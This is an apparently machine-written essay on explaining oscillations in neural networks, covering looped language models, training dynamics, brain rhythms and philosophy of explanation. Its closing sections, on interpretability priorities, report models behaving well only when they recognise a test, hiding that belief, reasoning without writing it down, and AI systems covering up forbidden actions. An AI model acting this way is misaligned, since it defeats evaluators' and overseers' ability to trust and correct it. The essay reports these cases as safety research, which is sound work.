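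Experiments on stability in other language models do not settle the question either. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro, whose accuracy on mathematics questions falls if it runs for too many passes. After eight passes, accuracy was about 20 per cent below its peak. Training the model to approach stable fixed points reduced the drop to about 8 per cent and raised the peak. However, Blayney's group found that Ouro's states drift, so this is evidence that drift, rather than orbiting, can do harm. Whether looped language models should learn fixed points at all is still contested, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026).

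The most direct test comes from smaller looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found that one of them, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, overshoots its solution and lands on alternate sides of it at successive passes. Near the solution, the model approximately follows

u_{t+1} = −r u_t

e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t

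where u is the alternating part of the distance from the solution, e is the rest, and r is between 0 and 1. The matrix A describes how e would settle by itself, and B describes how the alternation disturbs it. If r is close to 1, the alternation fades slowly and keeps disturbing everything else. It takes about 7 passes to shrink to 1 per cent of its size when r is 0.5, but about 90 when r is 0.95.

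Park and Rusch tested this in the original model. They took a state close to the solution, halved or removed only the alternating part, and let the unmodified model continue. The linear equations predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how many passes would be saved, without being fitted to the later passes. The decoded answer did not change. Predictions and results agreed similarly well for a second puzzle solver, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which spirals towards its solution.

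Near the solution, then, the oscillation only wastes time. But when Park and Rusch kept suppressing the alternation before the answer had stabilised, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model performed worse. The oscillation may help the model find the answer, or the same part of the state may carry other information that the suppression also removed. Either way, a researcher who tested only the late passes would have wrongly concluded that the model could do without this part of its state.

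### Oscillating weights during training

The oscillations so far are in a network's activity as it processes an input. During training, the weights themselves can oscillate from one update to the next. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, calculates the slope of the loss (a measure of the network's errors) and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss L, and η for the step size, or learning rate.

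With a single weight x and the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, the slope is Sx and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If the curvature is 10, four step sizes give these results from a starting value of 1:

| Step size η | Multiplier | First five values of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 |
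| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33, 1.46 |

Once η exceeds 1/S, each step overshoots the minimum, so x changes sign every time. Once η exceeds 2/S, each overshoot is larger than the last. The puzzle solver alternates in the same way. The cause is similar to that of the oscillation in the delayed inhibitory loop, in that the correction is too strong for the system's state when it arrives.

A real network has many weights, and the highest curvature of its loss in any direction is called the sharpness. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training doesn't fail when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, although the argument above predicts that it should. As *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η and stays near it, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

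*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an image-recognition network trained at a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing more and more widely along the direction of highest curvature, and the loss rose. Before training could break down, the sharpness fell below 200 and the swings shrank.

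An earlier analysis by Alex Damian and colleagues explains the rescue. Suppose the weights are a distance x from their average position w̄, along the direction u of highest curvature. The slope there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The middle term changes sign with x, which makes the weights swing back and forth. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign whichever way the weights swing and always pushes them towards lower sharpness. This push gets stronger as the swings widen. Once the sharpness has fallen below 2/η, the swings die down, the push weakens, and the sharpness can rise again.

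### Predicting the average path with a central flow

The individual swings are often chaotic, especially when several directions reach the threshold together. Cohen and colleagues therefore set out to predict only the average path. Over a few steps the average of x is zero, so the middle term disappears, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². This gives a smooth equation, called a central flow:

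dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

To find σ², the team used the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the push from the oscillations exactly cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise:

σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

A more general version handles several oscillating directions at once, and reduces to ordinary smooth descent when there are none.

Nothing in the equation for σ² was fitted to the size of the oscillations, so comparing its predictions with the measured oscillations is a real test. In the image-recognition network, the equation accurately predicted their average squared size, even when the weights oscillated along three directions at once. The central flow also stayed close to the actual weights over thousands of steps, while a smooth path without the oscillation term moved steadily away from them. The predicted average loss matched the measured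 loss for several kinds of network and several step sizes. Results were similar for RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

This comparison also shows that the oscillations keep the weights out of sharply curved regions and lead them to different places than they would otherwise reach. The oscillations also make the loss fall more slowly along the average path. Cohen and colleagues did not examine how this changes the finished network's performance on new data.

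The theory assumes that the sharpness is regulated in order to calculate σ², and does not explain why the sharpness rises. Its predictions get worse with large step sizes and after sudden spikes in the loss. It also averages away the slower cycle in which the sharpness rises and falls. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces that cycle by giving the size of the oscillations its own equation, so that their size lags behind the sharpness.

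Cohen and colleagues modelled only training runs that used the whole training set for every step. Language models train on a small random batch at each step, which adds noise. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) notes that the original results hold mainly for very large batches, but that a related threshold exists for small ones. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that a form of the regime adapted to random batches is widespread in language-model training. Central flows for training on random batches have yet to be worked out.

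### How far each explanation has got

The cases differ in how far researchers have gone beyond observing an oscillation:

| Oscillation | Reproduced in a reduced model | Predicted under new conditions | Shown to affect behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase memories in recurrent networks | Yes, with two phase equations | Yes, for new reference frequencies and amplitudes | Yes, the phase is the network's answer |
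| Orbits in Huginn | No | No | No |
| Alternation in a puzzle solver | Yes, near the solution | Yes, after halving or removing the alternation | Yes, it delays settling; suppressing it early harms performance |
| Weights during training | Yes, on average | Yes, for several networks and step sizes | It changes the path of training; the effect on the finished network is unclear |

Researchers could read and change every number in all four cases, so access does not explain these differences. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the main obstacle to understanding how networks learn is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". In the better-explained cases, researchers found a few quantities that describe the oscillation, such as a phase, a distance from the solution or an average squared swing, and could then calculate the expected effect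 of a change.

A useful first test for Huginn would not need a reduced model. An orbiting state is in a different place after each pass, so a researcher could stop the loop at every point of one orbit and compare the next-token predictions. If they differ, the orbit affects the output. If they are the same, the orbit could still affect the output indirectly, because later tokens draw on the states of earlier ones. The researcher could check this by holding the orbiting state at its average and seeing whether the rest of the answer changes.

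## Standards for an adequate explanation

Researchers can predict how the alternation in a puzzle solver will respond when they halve it, but nobody can yet make such predictions about Huginn's orbits. This may mean that the alternation is better explained, but philosophers of science disagree about whether successful prediction is enough for an explanation and, if it isn't, what is missing. In neuroscience the argument is mainly between a standard that requires identifying a system's parts and how they produce the behaviour, and one that requires showing why systems with different parts behave alike.

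### The mechanist standard

The first standard comes from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who argued in 2000 that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it: its parts, their activities, and their organisation in space and time. In a PING rhythm, the parts are pyramidal cells and interneurons. The pyramidal cells excite the interneurons, which inhibit them in turn. The organisation includes which cells connect and how long the inhibition lasts.

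Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, applied this standard to equations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a phenomenon is to show what produces it, and therefore what would change it.
2. A model can fit a phenomenon, and even predict it, although nothing in the model stands for anything that produces it.
3. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough for explanation.
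4. A model explains only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Otherwise it redescribes the phenomenon.

A sine wave fitted to one second of theta illustrates the second premise. It will predict the next few cycles fairly well, but it gives no information about what would stop the oscillation.

One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People can wag their two index fingers half a cycle out of step, but if they speed up, the fingers suddenly fall into step. If φ is the gap between the fingers' phases, this equation reproduces the switch:

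dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The out-of-step movement is stable only while b is greater than a/4, and the model assumes that b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up. By the mechanist standard, the model is a description, because φ, a and b refer to the movement and not to anything in the nervous system.

An equation of the same form gives a simplified picture of how the recurrent networks of Pals and colleagues hold two memories as two phases of an oscillation. The researchers calculated the coupling between the phases from the trained weights, so they know what it stands for in the network. This supports Kaplan and Craver, because the same mathematics can describe one system and explain another depending on how the equation is linked to the system's parts.

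By this standard, the account of theta in the 2016 model of CA1 is incomplete, because it includes the cells and their activities but does not explain why the pyramidal cells need most of the cycle to recover. Craver calls an explanation with such gaps a mechanism sketch.

The main objection to the mechanist standard is that it puts little weight on knowing which details do not matter. A researcher could meet the standard for each of two lobsters by describing every synapse. If the synapses differ greatly between the animals, the two descriptions would still not explain why both have the same pyloric rhythm.

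### The minimal-model standard

In 2014 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended a different kind of explanation, using an example from physics. Fluids made of different molecules flow in similar patterns, and so does a crude simulation in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid. The grid is a poor likeness of any real fluid, so it cannot explain the flow by portraying the molecules accurately. Their argument has four steps:

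1. Systems with different parts sometimes behave alike.
2. Separate descriptions of their parts do not explain the likeness, because the descriptions differ.
3. What does explain it is a demonstration that the differing details have no effect on the behaviour, together with the few features that do.
4. A minimal model with those few features can therefore help to explain real systems, even if most of its elements correspond to nothing in them.

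Neurons provide a similar case. Many types can fire very slowly when their input is only just strong enough, although they have different ion channels. Close to the threshold, the equations for all these neurons reduce to

dx/dt = I + x²

where x is a rescaled voltage and I is the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. The time x takes to climb from very low to very high values is π/√I, so the firing rate is proportional to √I. Quadrupling the excess input doubles the rate, whichever channels the cell has. A list of each cell's channels would not reveal this.

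The theory of the Hopf bifurcation explains why the amplitude of a rhythm that starts smoothly grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, whether interneurons alone produce the rhythm or a loop with pyramidal cells does. Because both circuits follow this rule, watching a rhythm grow cannot show which of them produced it.

This standard is demanding because it requires showing that the details are irrelevant. Brunel and Hakim's inhibitory network, for example, never oscillated when its delays were exponentially distributed. A modeller who assumed that only the average delay mattered would have explained a rhythm that the network could not produce with those delays.

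Mechanists also object that the few features that matter are ordinary causes, so a minimal model still explains by mapping onto the system, only more coarsely. For brain rhythms this seems mostly right. The gain and delay in the simple feedback equation represent how strong and how late the real inhibition is, even though they belong to no single cell. Gervais considers another defence of dynamical models, that they provide understanding. This is harder to assess, because people can feel they understand an equation that leaves out the cause they need to change.

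The choice between the standards depends largely on the question. An experimenter who wants to stop theta in one animal needs to know the parts that produce it, but explaining why theta survives large differences between animals requires knowing which parts are irrelevant.

### A worm that steers by smell

Scientists often combine these approaches. *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience* (Zednik, 2018) gives the example of how the worm *C. elegans* steers towards the source of a chemical. The worm sweeps its head from side to side as it crawls and gradually turns in the direction where the concentration rises fastest.

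Biologists have mapped all the connections in the worm's nervous system, but the map does not explain any particular behaviour. Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer began with the neurons that might be relevant to steering, including 12 chemical-sensing neurons, 28 motor neurons of the head and neck, and 234 neurons connecting the two groups. They removed weak and roundabout connections, along with sensory and motor neurons that earlier ablation studies had not linked to steering, which left only four classes of neuron.

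Researchers put a small circuit into a simulated worm and used an evolutionary search to find connection strengths that made the worm steer well. It resembled real worms in ways they had not expected, such as how its direction of travel related to its tendency to turn.

A dynamical analysis then showed how the circuit steered. The neck motor neurons on one side of the body were most sensitive to the chemical signal at the point in the sweep when those on the other side were least sensitive. The same signal could therefore turn the worm in different directions at different moments, which bent its path towards the source.

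Each kind of model supplied something the others could not. The map gave the candidate parts, the simulation showed that a few of them were enough, and the dynamical analysis gave their role. The explanation is still only a hypothesis about living worms, because the search selected strengths that produced steering, and a different set might steer by another method. But recordings can test a prediction of Izquierdo and Beer's analysis, that the real motor neurons' sensitivity changes over the sweep in the same way.

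### Deciding what a simulation should explain

Both standards assume that the researcher has specified what needs explaining (the explanandum), but large simulations can be built without specifying it. Miłkowski (2015) argues in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that this makes it hard to establish what a simulation explains and practically impossible to test the simulation.

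He contrasts Blue Brain with Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million much simpler neurons from Chris Eliasmith's laboratory. Spaun's builders wanted to explain how a brain performs eight particular tasks. Blue Brain contained far more biological detail, but Henry Markram had said its purpose was to "aid our understanding of brain function and dysfunction", a goal that no simulation could clearly fail to meet. The later result about calcium avoids this problem because the change from bursting to irregular firing was a specific phenomenon that the team could look for in real slices.

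For Miłkowski, an explanation is complete if it contains all the causally relevant detail and nothing else. A complete explanation of how a mousetrap catches mice does not need to include who made the spring. Completeness therefore depends on what is being explained, and no simulation is complete in general. More detail may even make an explanation worse, because a model as complicated as the brain would be just as hard to understand.

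A result about a rhythm can reverse depending on what is being explained. In the 2016 CA1 model, neurogliaform cells are necessary for power between 5 and 10 Hz, but the pyramidal cells can still oscillate without them, since muting them left a stronger rhythm at about 14 Hz.

Researchers can also set out to explain one phenomenon that turns out to be several. Miłkowski's example is the Wason task, a reasoning puzzle. Its wording is ambiguous, so people may have been solving different problems, and a theory of their average performance may explain nothing that happens in any one person. Explaining "theta in CA1" carries the same risk, because one form of theta in isolated tissue depends on PV+ cells and another apparently does not.

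Finally, a simulation can match the outcome of a process without matching the process itself. Miłkowski considers only models that match both to be explanatory. When Romani and colleagues drove their model with a rhythm from CA3, it matched the outcome by producing theta at the right frequency, but it did not match the process, because its cells fired at nearly the same phase instead of spreading out over the cycle.

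### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

It is hard to tell whether a method explains a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by studying a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed it as if it were a brain.

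"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion experiment that disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games, so a careless researcher might have concluded that they were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

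Jonas and Kording knew that a transistor necessary for only one of three games was not specific to that game. The transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which any program may use. A game can depend on a transistor the other two don't need because it happens to use that transistor's operation in a different way. We can therefore infer little from the results about what the transistor does, or about which other games would need it.

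The researchers also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors to imitate the local field potential. The averages had power spectra that resembled those of brain recordings, but these revealed little about how the chip worked. The researchers then looked for patterns shared by many transistors and found activity related to the chip's clock, the signal that keeps its operations in step. However, they could identify this activity because they already knew the chip had a clock.

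Jonas and Kording argued that the differences between a brain and a microprocessor do not excuse the methods' failure on the chip, since nobody had shown that the methods work only on systems unlike a chip. They accepted that brains evolved, that brain cells work in parallel, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They also warned against generalising too readily. The differences are a weaker objection for interpretability than for neuroscience, because a trained network runs on a computer, and researchers have the same complete access to it that Jonas and Kording had to the chip.

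A better reply is that starting a video game was a poor choice of behaviour to test. If the experiment had tested whether the chip could add two numbers, the lesions would have pointed towards the adding circuit. That is true, but the researcher would first need to suspect that the chip adds numbers. The experiment therefore counts more against lesioning everything and hoping an explanation will emerge than against using lesions to test a definite hypothesis.

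### From finding a component to explaining its role

Many interpretability studies stop at the point Jonas and Kording warned about. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that researchers often treat finding a component that affects a behaviour as explaining it. This can mislead people who want to use the result. For example, researchers had found layers of a language model that carried factual information, but a later study showed that changing those layers was not necessarily an effective way to edit the facts.

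Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a network at the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. The first level describes what the register does, which is add prices. The second describes the procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits and carrying the one. The third describes the gears or silicon chips that carry out the procedure.

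Work at one level can narrow the search at another. According to Vilas's group, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but understood them better only after theorists proposed the steps that the processing required. To study one such step, dividing speech into segments, neuroscientists found it useful to ignore the detailed wiring and look at the oscillations of whole groups of neurons.

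Marr's levels are better suited to explaining an oscillation that performs a task than one that is a byproduct. In the networks of Pals and colleagues, the task is to remember which of two pulses arrived, the procedure is to store the answer in the phase of an oscillation, and the trained connections carry it out. Some untrained looped models also oscillate, and a researcher who asks what task their oscillation performs may invent one. In such cases, the computational level can still describe the model's overall behaviour, but the explanation of the oscillation may lie entirely at the implementation level.

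Hu and colleagues focus on the steps between an observation and a claim about a mechanism, starting with whether to study a neuron, a feature, a circuit or the activity of a whole population. They want researchers to treat as a hypothesis the common assumption that the explanation lies wherever their method gave a good result. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists could still read information about a task from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. Sparse synchrony is an even clearer case, because the rhythm is nearly invisible in any one neuron.

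A researcher who can read some information from a network also needs to check that the network uses it, by changing the information and seeing whether later activity changes as expected. Brain scans can reveal the category of an object someone is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, someone might read a digit from the position of a state on one of Huginn's orbits even if nothing later in the model depends on that position.

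Even a successful intervention shows only that a behaviour depends on a component (its causal relevance), not what the component does (its causal role). Hu and colleagues cite finches whose song collapsed after sudden silencing but recovered after a lesion, and language models whose later layers compensate for a missing attention head. In both cases, the effect of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

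To find a component's role, a researcher should state the operation it supposedly performs and use that to predict what an intervention would do, including when the effect should appear and which quantities should and should not change. Bezaire's group did something close to this when they replaced the neurogliaform cells' slow inhibition with a fast current. The theta rhythm returned, which it should not have done if the slow current had paced it.

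Once researchers know the roles of several components, they still need to find how those roles depend on one another and what stays the same in other networks. Hu's group cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. If that happens, the researcher may need to go back and choose a different object of study.

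These principles would have prevented several of the mistakes in work on rhythms. But they do not specify how much evidence is enough, and Hu and colleagues support them with past cases rather than evidence that following them leads to better explanations.

### How measurement choices change a patching result

Another of the group's principles is that every such inference depends on how the researcher measures. In activation patching, for example, one of the two runs usually has a corrupted input, and researchers can corrupt it in different ways.

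One way is to replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". Both are famous buildings in European capitals, so a component that responds only to "famous building" has much the same activation in both runs. Patching it changes little, and the researcher finds the components that distinguish the two buildings. Another way, which tests a different hypothesis, is to add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower". This may destroy the information that the text is about a building, so restoring the "famous building" component can help move the model towards the right answer.

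Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared noise and replacement in 2023. When they looked for the parts of a model that recall facts, certain middle layers stood out much more with noise than with replacement. They generally preferred replacement because noise can put the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use.

The metric matters too. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose that only Paris and Rome are plausible, and let d be the score for Paris minus the score for Rome. The probability of Paris is then 1/(1 + e^(−d)). In this invented example, the researcher starts with the Colosseum run and inserts activations from the Eiffel Tower run:

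| Activations inserted | Score gap d | Recovery measured by d | Probability of Paris | Recovery measured by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Component A | −2 | 25% | 11.9% | 10% |
| Component B | −2 | 25% | 11.9% | 10% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Component C | −6 | −25% | 0.2% | −2% |
| All | 4 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

Components A and B contribute equally and independently to the score gap. Measured by probability, each seems to recover only 10 per cent of the effect, while the pair recovers 50 per cent, as if they depended on each other. Component C pushes the model away from Paris as strongly as A pushes towards it. This effect is obvious in the score gap but hardly changes the probability of Paris, which is already close to zero. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in a real model, where probability could miss components that push it away from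 the right answer.

The score gap they recommended can also miss components that matter. A component that raises the scores of all cities equally leaves the gap unchanged, even if the model would not have named a city without it. This is acceptable when explaining why the model chose Paris over Rome, but not when explaining why it named a city at all. As with theta, the researcher should decide what to explain before choosing the metric.

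### Explanations that fit anything

A method can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each, about ten will look significant by luck.

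Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its most common methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

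For oscillations, the alternative explanations to test against are often easy to state. A supposed rhythm should stand out from the aperiodic background, and a claim that training gave an orbit its function should hold up against untrained models that also oscillate. It is harder to choose an alternative for a more complicated explanation. Comparison with a random network is a weak test, and many conflicting explanations can pass much stricter ones, as the non-identifiable circuits in small trained networks show.

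In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues list validation among the field's open problems and complain that researchers often treat a plausible hypothesis as a conclusion. They suggest testing methods on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know, much as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. They also suggest judging explanations by whether they predict surprising behaviour or help with practical tasks.

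They also find problems at the earlier stages. Sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce part of a network's activity, and the explanation may be in the part they leave out. They also divide up the activations, whereas a mechanism has to include the operations that turn one set of activations into the next. Descriptions of individual features are often based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, so they may be wrong about weaker activations.

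### The objection to complete explanation

Some researchers now doubt that complete explanation is a sensible goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks after finding progress disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still made substantial errors, and self-repair made causal experiments hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with long chains of reasoning in large models, where the most important behaviours occur.

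The team mainly argues that researchers can solve important problems without deep understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

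This is a useful partial explanation, though it does not show how the model recognises a test. As with every ablation, subtracting a direction may change other things besides the recognition of tests, just as muting a cell type changes how much every other cell fires. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the hard part is verifying that a change in behaviour is not a side effect. Subtracting other directions of the same size would be one useful control.

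Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

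Part of the reason is urgency. Safety researchers have relied heavily on reading what models write as they reason, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". An explanation found ten years from now would not help those investigations.

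*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this work that turns activations into text. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team confirmed its findings with other methods, which was needed because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to describe the model's reasoning faithfully. Lindsey thinks the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

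Researchers can use a partial explanation to decide where to look, to predict behaviour under conditions like those already tested, and sometimes to change that behaviour. Neuroscience has many such explanations. For example, cooling the septum slows theta oscillations, and researchers can use that fact in experiments before they know where theta originates.

### The case for seeking complete explanations

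Some safety questions require showing that something is absent from a model. For example, an auditor may want to know whether *anything* in a model would lead it to deceive its users. Finding one mechanism for deception does not rule out a second. Removing the first and seeing the deception stop does not rule it out either, if the second operates only in situations that the test did not include. To rule out other mechanisms, the auditor needs to either explain everything in the network that could affect the behaviour or give a good argument that the unexplained parts cannot affect it.

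Under Miłkowski's definition, a complete explanation needs only what is causally relevant to the behaviour being explained, so a complete explanation of why a model recognised one test could be quite short. The pragmatists have given up on something much larger, a complete account of the whole network. But explaining why a model will *never* do something requires an account that covers most of the network, even under his definition. The DeepMind team describes such work as one bet among several.

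Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this bet is more likely to succeed than most researchers think. Many had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and must be untangled before anyone can understand them. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to poor tools and flaws in an early image model. After ordinary improvements to that model's design, 99–100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

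The essay also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 2–4 per cent remain unexplained. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may have started with one meaning and spread to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

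If the estimates are roughly right, they remove a serious obstacle, because researchers would know which parts to study. They would then be about where neuroscientists were with CA1 before the full-scale simulations, when the cell types were familiar but nobody could explain why a theta cycle lasts as long as it does. Even with a label for every neuron, interpretability researchers would still have to find out how the neurons act together and predict what happens when someone changes them.
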